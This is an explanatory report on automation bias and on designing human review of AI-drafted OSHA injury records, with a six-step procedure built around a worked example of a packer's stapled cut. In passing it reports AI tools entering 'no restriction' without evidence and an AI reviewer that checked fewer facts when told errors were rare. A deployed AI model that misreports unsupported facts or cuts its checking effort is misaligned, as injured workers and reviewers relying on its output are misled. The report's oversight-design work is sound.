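Other experiments measure what happens when a model gives an expert the wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half could see the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

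Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave the first group an average of 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The second group's average includes the three cases with sound advice. If that group did as well as the first on those cases, the planted errors lowered its scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. The trial does not show how often physicians caught the errors, because a physician could reach the right diagnosis without reading the advice.

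In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a tool that ran on Llama-4 Scout and cited its sources, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. In 17 of these, the physician gave up the right answer.

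Most of those reversals happened when the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more willing to see support for CORA's. The result is still a reason for caution about source links, which connect a field in a draft to the source text for it. A link from "no restriction" to the clinic's sentence "may return to work tomorrow" looks like proof, even if the next sentence forbids lifting.

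Pathologists did much better in a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where they diagnosed lung tissue with and without help from a model that analyzes images. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction and made a worse diagnosis as a result in only 12. Twelve out of 120 is not a miss rate, because the 12 exclude cases where the pathologist would have been wrong anyway. But the pathologists had the tissue images in front of them and interpret such images as their ordinary job, while a clerk who checks a summary without the clinic's note has neither advantage.

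### Does a more accurate tool make people check less?

An often-quoted experiment from before language models were common in offices suggests that it does. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an algorithm that was right about 75 or about 85 percent of the time, or a perfect one. He also told them roughly how accurate their algorithm was.

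The table covers the 32 applications that followed 12 practice ones and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Accuracy and time are the control group's averages plus each algorithm's estimated effect.

| Algorithm | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters were right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does not apply | 72% | 20 |
| 75 percent accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
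| 85 percent accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 |

There is strong evidence that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect algorithms put in less effort, spending about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the worse one. The evidence that they also made worse decisions is weak. The gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and the gap on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular retelling from a book by Ethan Mollick, in which recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with none. In Dell'Acqua's own results they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

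The title also fits the results less well than it first appears. A recruiter who had fallen asleep and accepted every recommendation from the 85 percent algorithm would have been right 85 percent of the time. The recruiters were right 74 percent of the time, so their overrides lowered accuracy on balance. People can harm a result by checking too little or by overruling good output on a hunch. A reviewer of injury records is therefore more useful when she compares the draft with evidence than when she rereads it and asks whether it feels right.

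### A person and a model together

Trials of doctors with and without a language model show a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, reports no statistically significant improvement from access to GPT-4, although the model did well alone. In a second trial by Goh's group, on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

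Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 clinicians with an AI that gave either the first opinion or the second. According to *AI Consilium*, both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but neither was automatically better than the AI alone. A pooled analysis by Wang and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, found that clinicians with a language model do better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied widely, and Wang and colleagues found a substantial risk that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

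This may be a reason to let the model work alone on a written test case, where the doctor and the model have the same few paragraphs to go on. In the packer's case, the supervisor also knows that this packer lifts boxes every week, and the model does not. A test in which the person knows nothing extra will underestimate what a supervisor like this one adds.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and explained automation bias by how people divide their attention among tasks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which summarises their work, adds that people skip independent checks most when they have a lot on their minds, and that a fluent explanation makes a language model seem more credible. A reviewer who reads a tidy paragraph about the packer's hand may assume that the tool processed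 both pages from the clinic.

Rare errors give the reviewer a more rational motive to check less. A check is worth its cost when

q × c × L > t

where q is the share of drafts with an error, c is the catch rate, L is the time that an escaped error costs and t is the time that the check takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses 27 minutes for a full check and 10 hours for an escaped error. If the check finds every error, it pays once more than 4.5 percent of drafts are faulty. If it finds only a third of them, the figure rises to 13.5 percent. The reviewer also spends the 27 minutes herself, while the company or the packer usually bears the cost of the error, so she has a reason to stop checking sooner than they would like.

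*Counting the Bandages* tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. When its instructions put the error rate at 3 percent instead of the true 30 percent, it looked up 7.2 fewer facts per draft. How a program responds to prices in a prompt is weak evidence of how people behave. The human experiments do not settle the matter either, because most used far more errors than a good tool would make. Four of Biro's 18 drafts were faulty, as were half the cases for one group in Pakistan. The study of pathologists is an encouraging exception, since its model was wrong only 2.3 percent of the time.

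Fatigue had little effect in Dell'Acqua's experiment. Recruiters were about as accurate in the second half of the task as in the first, although they spent less time on each application. But the task took only about an hour, so the result is weak evidence about a supervisor who reviews six reports at the end of a double shift.

Time pressure can affect even an alert reviewer. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green of the University of Michigan, who points out that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Lack of time does the most damage when it limits how many sources the reviewer can open. With no lookups, the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught none of the faulty drafts. It caught 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. Again, these results are for a program, but a clerk with 72 seconds per form also has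 to skip most of the pages.

Anchoring means that people judge a question from whatever starting point they are given. A colleague's draft can cause it as easily as a machine's. If the draft describes a minor cut, the reviewer looks for details of a minor cut and reads "no lifting" as routine advice. Making the reviewer decide first removes that starting point, but a wrong answer shown afterwards can still sway her. Chanda's physicians all committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, and still gave up 17 correct answers out of 48.

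Lack of access to the facts differs from all of these because a more careful reviewer cannot make up for it. If she sees only "wound cleaned and dressed, returned to work", she cannot tell that the wound was stapled. She needs the clinic's note to find the omission. With the note, she can check for stitches, staples, prescriptions and restrictions without rewriting the description, because only a short list of facts decides whether a case is recordable. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal work, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the tool's work, but that goes a little too far for injury records.

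People with the right knowledge may catch omissions about as often as other errors. Biro's physicians caught both at similar rates, about a quarter to a third, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They had the patient's message in front of them and knew from their training what a safe reply should contain. A doctor can notice that a reply about chest pain fails to mention the emergency department, but a records clerk has no similar way to know that a clinic used staples on a given day.

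### What training and warnings achieved

The physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. A company therefore cannot treat a completed course as proof that its reviewers will catch errors. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

A more specific warning had some effect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, plus a rating and a red, amber or green signal for each case. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).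 The trial tested both parts of the warning together, so we can't tell from it which one helped. The signal probably accounted for much of the improvement, since physicians could use it to see which cases to doubt.

Three other language models supplied the rating behind that signal, so the warning can only be as reliable as their judgement, which may be seriously limited when it comes to omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes five kinds of attempt to make models better at spotting omissions in clinical notes, none of which made them reliable enough to use on single notes. A green light beside the packer's form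 would therefore be poor evidence that the form mentions the staples.

Adding explanations to AI output is a popular way to help reviewers catch errors, but it has a poor record. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, clinicians became less accurate when an AI gave them systematically biased recommendations, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. Explanations also give reviewers more text to read, and that text often comes from the same system that made the mistake.

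### From doctors to safety staff

None of the people in these experiments was a safety professional or a records clerk, so their catch rates do not transfer directly. A safety department might do better, because Form 301 is short and checking whether it mentions staples means comparing two documents to find a right answer, whereas diagnosing a difficult case calls for judgement.

People who check injury records could also do worse than the doctors did. The doctors were highly trained in the subject they were checking and knew they were in a study. Workplace reviewers may check records between other jobs, with less medical knowledge and no feedback on what they missed. The causes of missed errors probably apply to their work better than the study's numbers do. A company that wants to know its own catch rate has to measure it by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue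 and removing them before filing.

### Does requiring a reviewer help?

Green makes the strongest case against relying on a human reviewer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. The policies assume that people can do this effectively, but he argues that the evidence shows they cannot. Requiring human oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty tool look acceptable and puts the blame for failures on the reviewer instead of whoever chose the tool.

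He was writing about government decisions before the trials described here, but several later results support him. The physicians in Biro's study missed most of the planted errors. In TRADESAFE's experiment, fewer workers blamed the company's leadership or safety department for the same flawed procedure if someone had reviewed the AI draft, even though the review had not made the procedure any safer.

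Even a weak check leaves fewer errors in the log, provided the company changes nothing else. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of faulty forms reduces 20 to 14. But suppose that, because a person checks every form, the company feels safe buying a cheaper tool that produces 30 faulty forms instead of 20. The same reviewer now leaves 21 in the log, one more than the better tool would have left with no review. Green's objection is most convincing when a company uses the reviewer as a reason to skip testing the tool.

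Review seems to work when the reviewer has enough time, the evidence and the authority to reject the output, but the research supports these conditions unequally. Evidence has the most support, from the pathologists who had their images and, less directly, from Chanda's physicians, who nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they looked at its sources and found no support. Support for time comes from Goh's second trial, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and from the AI reviewer that caught more with more lookups. But extra time helps little when there is nothing more to check. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent 50% longer on each application than those with no AI, and were right only about three percentage points more often.

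None of these experiments varied the reviewer's authority. The doctors and recruiters could all overrule the machine without asking anyone. A clerk who finds that a draft left out the packer's staples may need a manager's approval to add the case to the log, and that manager's bonus may depend on a low injury rate. If the manager sends the form back with "keep it as first aid", the log stays wrong even though the clerk caught the error.

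## Building the review step for an incident report

A clerk may find an error and have no power to correct it, or have the power and never see the document that reveals the error. The procedure below is meant to prevent both. It has six steps:

1. Save the original words of the worker, the supervisor and the clinic before a model processes them.
2. Have the model copy facts into fields, with a source link for each, and leave a field blank if no document supports it.
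3. Have a person confirm the few facts that decide the case.
4. Apply the legal test with a rules engine.
5. Send unclear cases to someone who has the authority to decide them and a deadline for doing so.
6. Have a named person approve the entry.

An employer may have only 8 or 24 hours to report a severe injury, so reporting it cannot wait for this procedure. Whoever takes the first account should ask at once whether the incident caused a death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye, and call a manager if it did.

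### Step 1: save the original words

According to National Law Review, the usual sources for Form 301 are supervisor reports, employee statements, timekeeping records, medical work-status notes, workers' compensation reports, equipment logs and job descriptions. The company should store each document in its original form, with the date, in a folder that the model can read but not change.

It is better to keep the clinic's pages and limit who can open them than to keep only a tidied summary. Some companies will prefer the summary, which is shorter and holds less medical detail, but a reviewer needs the original pages to find what it omits.

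When a worker gives a spoken account, the company also needs to decide whether to keep the recording. A recording settles any dispute about what the worker said, but some workers will say less if they know the company is keeping it. A reasonable compromise is to read the transcript back to the worker, correct it on the spot and store the corrected text as the original.

Each case file also needs a list of the documents it should contain. If anyone mentions a clinic, the list should show "clinic note: expected" until the note arrives. Without the list, a file with a missing note looks the same as a file for a worker who never went to a clinic.

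This step is failing if the worker's and the supervisor's accounts share whole phrases, because one person or a chatbot probably wrote both. Another bad sign is a series of emails with perfect grammar from supervisors who don't normally write that way. They may be pasting their notes into a chatbot before sending them, in which case the "original" is already a model's draft.

### Step 2: put the facts into fields, with source links

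A model can turn the documents into a paragraph or into separate fields for treatment, restrictions, dates and so on. A paragraph is pleasant to read, but gaps are harder to spot in it. A reviewer can easily see that a treatment field is blank, but may think a paragraph is complete even if it never mentions treatment.

Each field should have one of three results: a value with a source link, "not mentioned", or "documents disagree". The difference between "no restriction" and "not mentioned" matters most. The model should enter "no restriction" only if it can link to words such as "full duty, no limits". Many tools enter "none" by default, which saves the reviewer a phone call but reports that there is no restriction without any evidence.

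Ordinary software can check part of the model's work by searching the stored document for the exact words in the link and clearing the field if they aren't there. This stops invented quotations, but the model can still link to real words that don't support the value, or ignore the next sentence. If the clinic's page is a scan, the link should open the image as well as the extracted text, since the software may have misread the handwriting.

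The rule for "documents disagree" needs thought, because a similar rule made a large difference in *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented citations. The tools that let a model query several databases found 97 to 99 percent of the invented citations but also flagged 43 to 48 percent of the real ones, because the model flagged a citation as soon as one database returned no match. *HALLMARK* then compared two fixed rules on the same search results. Flagging a citation if any database lacked it wrongly flagged 73 percent of real citations, while flagging it only if the databases agreed it was missing wrongly flagged 5 percent.

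Incident files have the same problem as citations. The clinic's note mentions staples, but the supervisor's email doesn't, because he saw the wound only with its dressing on. If the tool treats that omission as a disagreement, it will flag nearly every case. It should report a disagreement only when two documents give incompatible facts, such as "staples" and "Steri-Strips".

This step is failing if the model almost never leaves a field blank. Real incident files have gaps, so a month of complete forms is more likely to result from the model filling fields without evidence than from supervisors becoming thorough.

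### Step 3: confirm the facts that decide the case

The reviewer should spend most of her time on four questions:

- What treatment did the worker receive, including how the clinic closed any wound?
- Did the worker miss a day after the day of the injury, or did a clinician recommend it?
- Did anyone restrict the worker's duties, and does the restriction cover something the worker does at least once a week?
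- Did something at work cause the injury, contribute to it or make an existing condition worse?

She also notes whether the case is new and whether any of the rarer outcomes applies, such as loss of consciousness.

These facts come from different people. The clinic knows about the treatment, and the supervisor knows whether the packer routinely lifts boxes. Timekeeping records show whether the packer came to work, but they are not enough to determine how many days to record. The employer records the days off or on restricted duty that a clinician recommended, even if the employee worked through them, according to National Law Review's *OSHA Recordkeeping and Reporting Guidance for Employers, Part I* (2025).

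OSHA tells employers that workers' compensation decisions do not affect whether a case is recordable, so the reviewer has to judge whether an injury was work-related from the work and the accident. A letter from the insurer denying the claim can lead both the model and the reviewer to conclude wrongly that it was not.

#### Showing the draft first or asking for a decision first

When the draft comes first, the reviewer sees the model's answers and corrects them. This is fast, and it works well for fields such as the worker's job title, where a mistake is easy to see and rarely matters much. But she starts from the model's version of the accident. When the decision comes first, she answers the four questions from the originals before the screen shows the model's answers beside hers.

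Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick judgement and make the person reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and a requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment from before ChatGPT, found that such features reduced overreliance on AI more than showing people an explanation of its recommendation. The difference was statistically significant, but a safety department can't infer from that how many errors a similar screen would prevent. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning roughly that they enjoy thinking hard, benefited disproportionately, so a reviewer who finds the work tedious may gain less.

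The experiment also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they liked and trusted it. A company should therefore expect complaints about a decision-first screen, but they wouldn't prove that the screen doesn't work. The complaints may still be justified, since *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. Asking the reviewer to decide every field on Form 301 before seeing the draft would probably have that effect.

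It is best for the reviewer to answer the four questions before seeing the draft, and to start from the draft for everything else. The main added work is reading. If the packer's account, the supervisor's email and the clinic's two pages come to 700 words, a person who reads 250 words a minute needs just under three minutes. For 600 such reports a year, that is 28 hours.

The physicians in Chanda's study decided first and still gave up some correct answers when the tool was wrong. The screen should therefore prompt a reviewer who switches to the model's answer to cite, as her reason, a passage she missed in the originals.

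#### What source links do for speed and accuracy

*HoT* (2025) tested a feature similar to a source link, in which a language model highlighted the facts in a question and marked where it used each one in its answer. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers, some to arithmetic word problems and some to questions about short passages.

People took an average of 47 seconds per answer with highlights and 62 without, a saving of nearly 25 percent. When the model was right, they recognised this 84 percent of the time with highlights and 79 percent without. But the highlights also tended to make people believe that wrong answers were right. Reviewers of injury records need to be good at catching wrong drafts, since a correct draft would have gone into the log correctly without review.

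Source links are still worth having, because a reviewer who can't find the relevant sentence will soon stop looking for it. To reduce the danger, a link should open the whole page at the right place, not a short extract, so that the reviewer sees "may return to work tomorrow" with the sentence about lifting below it. Hiding the links until she has answered the four questions also helps.

#### Warnings and false alarms

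Highlighting uncertain fields seems useful, and coloured signals probably helped the physicians in the Pakistan trial. But errors are rarer in a real queue than in that trial, so most warnings may be false alarms.

*HALLMARK* reports that if 2 percent of citations are invented, which the researchers consider realistic, only 16.3 percent of the flags from the best independent checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to incident reports. Suppose 12 of 600 drafts contain a material error, and a checker flags 80 percent of faulty drafts and 5 percent of sound ones. It would raise about 39 flags, of which about 10 would be correct. A reviewer who opens three false alarms for every real error may start to dismiss every flag.

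Unfamiliar material makes this worse. Eight of the 12 language models in *HALLMARK* flagged too many papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because they flagged anything unfamiliar. A model might similarly flag too many reports when a clinic changes its form or uses a new wound closure.

Thirty-nine warnings a year is manageable if each one points to something the reviewer can check in a few seconds. A warning such as "The word 'staples' appears on page 1 of the clinic's note but not in the draft" shows her where to look, while "Low confidence: treatment" does not. Ordinary software can produce the more specific warning by searching for a short list of words such as "suture", "staple", "prescribed" and "light duty". The search will raise false alarms over phrases like "no sutures needed" and miss words in bad handwriting, so it should add to the reviewer's reading, not replace it.

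#### One button or four confirmations

A reviewer can press a single "approve" button in a second without checking anything. Confirming every field separately takes more effort, but people can learn to click through a long column of boxes just as automatically, and the company then has dozens of ticks that look like evidence of careful checking.

It makes the most sense for the reviewer to confirm the answers to the four deciding questions separately and approve the rest together. She should choose each answer from a list ("stitches", "staples", "glue", "Steri-Strips", "bandage only", "other", "can't tell") instead of ticking "correct", because choosing "staples" requires her to know how the clinic closed the wound. Neither *HoT* nor *To Trust or to Think* tested this recommendation, so it rests on reasoning. A company with enough reports could try both screens for a few months and see which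 one helps reviewers catch more seeded errors.

### Step 4: apply the test with a rules engine

OSHA publishes the test as a flowchart of four yes-or-no questions, which makes it easy to turn into software. If all four answers are yes, the employer must record the case. If the case is not new, the employer updates the earlier entry when necessary.

A rules engine has to handle missing answers as well as yes and no. For a new, work-related injury:

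- if at least one recording criterion is "yes", record the case;
- if every criterion is "no", don't record it;
- if none is "yes" and at least one is "unknown", stop and ask a person.

A badly built engine treats "unknown" as "no". If the draft described only a dressing and the restriction field was blank, it would leave the packer's case off the log, while the engine above would stop. If the reviewer has confirmed the staples but not the restriction, the engine above can classify the case as recordable, but it needs the reviewer to settle the restriction before it can choose a column on the log.

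The log column depends on the injury's most severe outcome. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a worker who misses several days and then dies. The employer ticks "death" and enters no days. *Medical Treatment Beyond First Aid*, from MTAS, a University of Tennessee service that advises local governments, describes a case close to the packer's. A hospital stitches a worker's cut, and the worker returns the next day with no restriction. That case belongs under "other recordable cases". If the reviewer finds the packer's staples but misses the lifting limit, the injury will be logged in the wrong column.

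#### OSHA's Recordkeeping Advisor

OSHA built a public tool of this kind, the OSHA Recordkeeping Advisor, long before language models were common. FMLink's *OSHA Web tool makes recordkeeping compliance easier* (2011) describes how it imitates a conversation with an expert on the rules. The tool asks questions, chooses the next one based on the answers, and helps the employer determine whether an injury is work-related and recordable. It keeps no record of the answers, so the employer has to save the questions, answers and result in the case file.

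The Advisor is a good model partly because of its limits. It gives no answer in cases it doesn't cover. Compliance Poster's *US DOL Announces New OSHA Recordkeeping Web Tool* reports that employers should then contact OSHA or get expert advice. OSHA also stressed at the launch that the tool was no substitute for the regulations, according to Safety and Health Magazine.

The Advisor may no longer be available. OSHA still had it in the menu of its record-keeping pages in June 2026. But *All Advisors*, the US Department of Labor's list of its interactive tools, didn't include it in August 2026, though it listed other OSHA tools, such as those on confined spaces and lead in construction. An employer should run a test case in the Advisor before planning to use it.

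*HiTool* (2025), from Hawaii's state safety agency, HIOSH, is a simpler alternative. Two of its six questions cover the exemptions for small employers and low-hazard industries, and the other four follow OSHA's flowchart. It is for employers under Hawaii's jurisdiction, but the logic is the same elsewhere because states have to use the federal criteria for deciding which injuries are recordable.

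HiTool also shows how a rules engine can be wrong. It presents its list of first-aid treatments as complete, but in June 2026 the list included the item on non-prescription medicine three times and left out tetanus shots and the cleaning of surface wounds, probably because of a copying mistake. An employer who took the list literally would log every scratch that a nurse had only rinsed.

#### Keeping the rules up to date

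A company should keep about twenty invented cases with known answers and run them whenever anyone edits the rules. A case in which a packer received Steri-Strips and a tetanus shot would have exposed the error in HiTool's list. The set should also include wounds closed with staples and with glue, a work restriction that lasts only for the day of the injury, and a case with the treatment left blank.

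The engine also needs an owner, because new treatments keep appearing. An October 2019 letter in OSHA's *Standard Interpretations* classifies closing a wound with Zipstitch or Clozex, two adhesive products that pull the edges together, as medical treatment. Later letters cover paraffin wax (October 2024) and red light therapy wraps (July 2025). National Law Review advises employers to check OSHA's website because the definition of first aid tends to shift and narrow. A check every three months would take the owner perhaps half an hour. Until someone adds a new product to the rules, the reviewer should choose "other", which sends the case to step 5.

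An employer with ten injuries a year needs only a person to answer a government tool's questions by hand. An employer with several hundred will save time by connecting its own engine to the confirmed fields. The step is failing if two cases with the same facts get different answers, or if reviewers keep changing a fact after seeing the result. A reviewer who changes "staples" to "bandage" after reading "record this case" may be correcting a mistake, but a second person should check the clinic's note.

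### Step 5: send unclear cases to someone who can decide

Some cases are still unclear after all the documents are in. OSHA's published questions cover many of them. In one, a doctor tells an employee not to use the left arm for a week, but the employee can do every part of the job with the right arm, only more slowly. In another, an injury happens half an hour after midnight on a shift that began the evening before, and the employer has to work out which days count. The reviewer should check whether OSHA has already answered the question before asking anyone else.

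Conflicting medical opinions are harder because they call for a judgement. National Law Review says the employer should choose the most authoritative recommendation and document why. A model can set out the opinions side by side, but a person has to give the reason for the choice and be ready to defend it to an inspector.

For most companies, the best reviewer is a safety director or occupational health nurse who is outside the site's chain of command and whose bonus doesn't depend on the site's injury count. The site manager knows the work best and is the fastest person to ask, but often has an interest in a low injury rate. A company lawyer has less interest in the rate but may take a week to reply. The reviewer must be able to put a case on the log over the site manager's objection. The manager can supply facts and argue, but cannot send the form back with an instruction to keep the case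 as first aid.

The internal deadline should come before the seven-day limit for recording a case. Giving the reviewer four days and the person who decides two would leave one day to spare. A company that keeps its records at headquarters has no extra time, because the regulation in the eCFR allows this only if the site can send the information there within the same seven days.

The company also has to choose what happens if nobody decides in time. It is safer to enter the case and correct the log if the missing facts show that it doesn't belong there, because a case left off by default can disappear without anyone having rejected it. Entering the case may raise the injury rate for a while, which gives the site manager a reason to find those facts.

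A growing backlog of old cases is a clear sign that this step is failing. So is an empty backlog, because a site with several hundred injuries a year will have some that are hard to classify. If every unclear case ends up classified as "not recordable", someone outside the site should reread a few.

### Step 6: approve by name

The model should write the Form 301 description only after the reviewer has confirmed the facts, and should base it on those facts and the original account. The engine's decision then doesn't depend on the description's wording, and a description that leaves out the staples conflicts with a field on the same screen.

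One person then approves the whole entry under their own login. A shared "Safety Team" account is easier during holidays, but nobody can tell later who looked at the clinic's note. One signature with a precise statement is usually better than two signatures, because two signers may each assume that the other did the checking. The statement could be "I compared the treatment, days away, restriction and cause with the original documents."

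The approval should apply only to the version the person saw. If anyone, including the model, changes a word afterwards, the entry goes back to "not approved". Otherwise someone could ask for a shorter description in May and put it under a signature from March. An audit trail, the stored history of drafts and approvals, lets people check later which version was approved.

The review step is failing if people approve entries while on leave, or if one person approves thirty in the last hour before a deadline.

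### The packer's case in six steps

Suppose the model makes the same mistake as before and reduces the clinic's two pages to a cleaned and dressed wound.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Save | The file holds the packer's account, the supervisor's email, the clinic's two pages and the timekeeping record. Only the clinic's pages mention staples. |
| 2. Extract | The model enters "wound cleaned and dressed", with a link to those words in the clinic's note. It leaves the restriction blank. |
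| 3. Confirm | The reviewer reads the clinic's pages before she sees the model's answers. She chooses "staples" and enters two days without lifting. The supervisor confirms that the packer lifts boxes every day. The screen then shows that she and the model disagree about the treatment. |
| 4. Apply the rules | The engine returns "record", under job transfer or restriction, with two days. |
| 5. Escalate | Nothing is unclear, so the case moves on. |
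| 6. Approve | The model writes a description that includes the staples and the restriction. The reviewer approves it on Friday 6 March, four days before the deadline. |

The reviewer discovers the staples in step 3, which requires stating how the clinic closed the wound. The source link would not have revealed them, because it leads to a passage that is genuine and accurate but doesn't mention them.

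If she had skipped the reading and copied the model's answer, the design would still have given her two chances to catch the error. The word search would have found "staples" in the clinic's note, and the engine would have stopped at the blank restriction field. To fill it in, she would have had to open the same two pages. A draft with a single approval button and "none" as the default restriction would not have given her any of these chances.

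### When the clinic's note never arrives

Now suppose a colleague puts a dressing on the cut and the packer finishes the shift. The packer types a short account before going home: "Cut my hand on the box knife, got it bandaged." The supervisor's email gives the same account. That evening the cut reopens, and the packer goes to a clinic, which closes it with staples and advises two days without lifting. The clinic sends its note to the staffing agency that employs the packer, and the agency files it. The packer needs the money, says nothing and lifts boxes on Wednesday as usual.

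The staples and the recommended restriction still make the case recordable, but every step of the review appears to work. The originals are in the file. The model links "bandaged" to the packer's own words. Nobody has mentioned a clinic, so the list of expected documents has no gap. The reviewer reads everything and asks the supervisor about restrictions, and the supervisor honestly answers that there are none. The engine correctly applies the law to these facts and returns "do not record". The reviewer then signs a truthful statement that the facts match the documents.

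Changing the review screen would not help, because the missing fact is not available on site. A more careful reviewer or a better model would reach the same answer.

Phoning every injured worker two days later might reveal treatment that the incident report missed. The caller could ask, "Did you see anyone about it afterwards, and what did they do?" At three minutes a call, 600 reports a year would take 30 hours. Calling only about cuts, burns, strains and blows to the head would take less. The company could also ask agencies, clinics and its insurer for a monthly list of the workers they have seen and compare the names with its incident reports. Neither method is certain to work, because workers may not answer the phone and agencies may not send their lists. If the employer learns later of treatment that makes the case recordable, it has to add the case to the log then.

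A missing note is less dangerous when somebody has mentioned a clinic, because the reviewer knows the file is incomplete. The reviewer should then choose "can't tell" for the treatment, even if the supervisor is sure it was "just a bandage". If the note hasn't arrived by the fourth day, the case goes to step 5.

### What the step costs

Reviewing 600 reports a year at 12 minutes each takes 120 hours, or a little over two hours a week. A reviewer might spend three minutes reading the originals, four answering the questions and looking at any disagreement, three reading the description and two tracking down a missing fact. These are planning figures, and a company should time its first fifty reports before relying on them.

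If one report in ten is a hard case that goes to step 5 and takes another 30 minutes there, a more senior person spends 30 more hours a year on review. With the phone calls, the total is 180 hours.

The workload also varies. A warehouse that gets 12 reports in an ordinary week may get 30 in the weeks before Christmas, which would take six hours to review when the reviewer is busiest. The recording deadline is still seven days, so the company needs a second trained reviewer to cover holidays and sick leave.

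*Counting the Bandages* estimates that an error that gets past review takes up 10 hours. On that estimate, a 12-minute check that catches every error saves time overall if more than 2 percent of drafts are faulty. If the check catches only a third of the errors, the threshold rises to 6 percent. This calculation counts only time and leaves out any harm a wrong record might do to the packer.

Cutting each check to two minutes would reduce the yearly total from 120 hours to 20, but the reviewer couldn't read 700 words of originals in that time. A company that can't spare 120 hours should instead reduce the number of reports that need this check.

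### Signs that the review is failing

Approvals within seconds are the clearest sign that reviewers aren't reading the originals. If reading them takes three minutes and half of the approvals take less than 40 seconds, the reviewers aren't reading them. A long review time is much weaker evidence that a reviewer did read them, since she may have left the form open while doing something else. It is more useful to check whether she opened the clinic's note, and whether she did so before answering the question about treatment.

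The edit rate, meaning the share of drafts that reviewers change, is harder to interpret. Leaving aside changes of style, it is roughly the share of drafts with an error multiplied by the catch rate. If reviewers correct 4 percent of drafts, it could be that 4 percent had errors and reviewers caught them all, or that 12 percent had errors and reviewers caught a third. In the second case, 48 of 600 reports would go into the record with an error.

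A low edit rate can mean good drafts, tired reviewers or both. The rate should fall when a company installs a better model, and it often does. To find out which explanation is right, the company has to know how many errors the drafts contained. It can plant errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers catch, or have a second person check some of the approved reports against the originals.

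A high edit rate doesn't prove careful review either. Someone who changes "sustained a laceration" to "cut" in every report will have a rate near 100 percent and may never have opened a clinic's note. The company should count changes to the four deciding facts separately from changes to the wording. It shouldn't set a target for either, because a reviewer who has to make a certain number of edits will make that many, probably by changing punctuation.

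## Letting some records through without individual review

A company that cannot review every report has to decide which ones a person will read. Many tools give each output a confidence score, which should show how likely the output is to be right. The company sets a confidence threshold, people check the outputs that score below it, and the rest take effect without individual review. This suits only tasks that don't need every output reviewed beforehand, such as coding closed cases or grouping near misses, and even then it is safe only if wrong outputs tend to get low scores.

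### What a confidence score means

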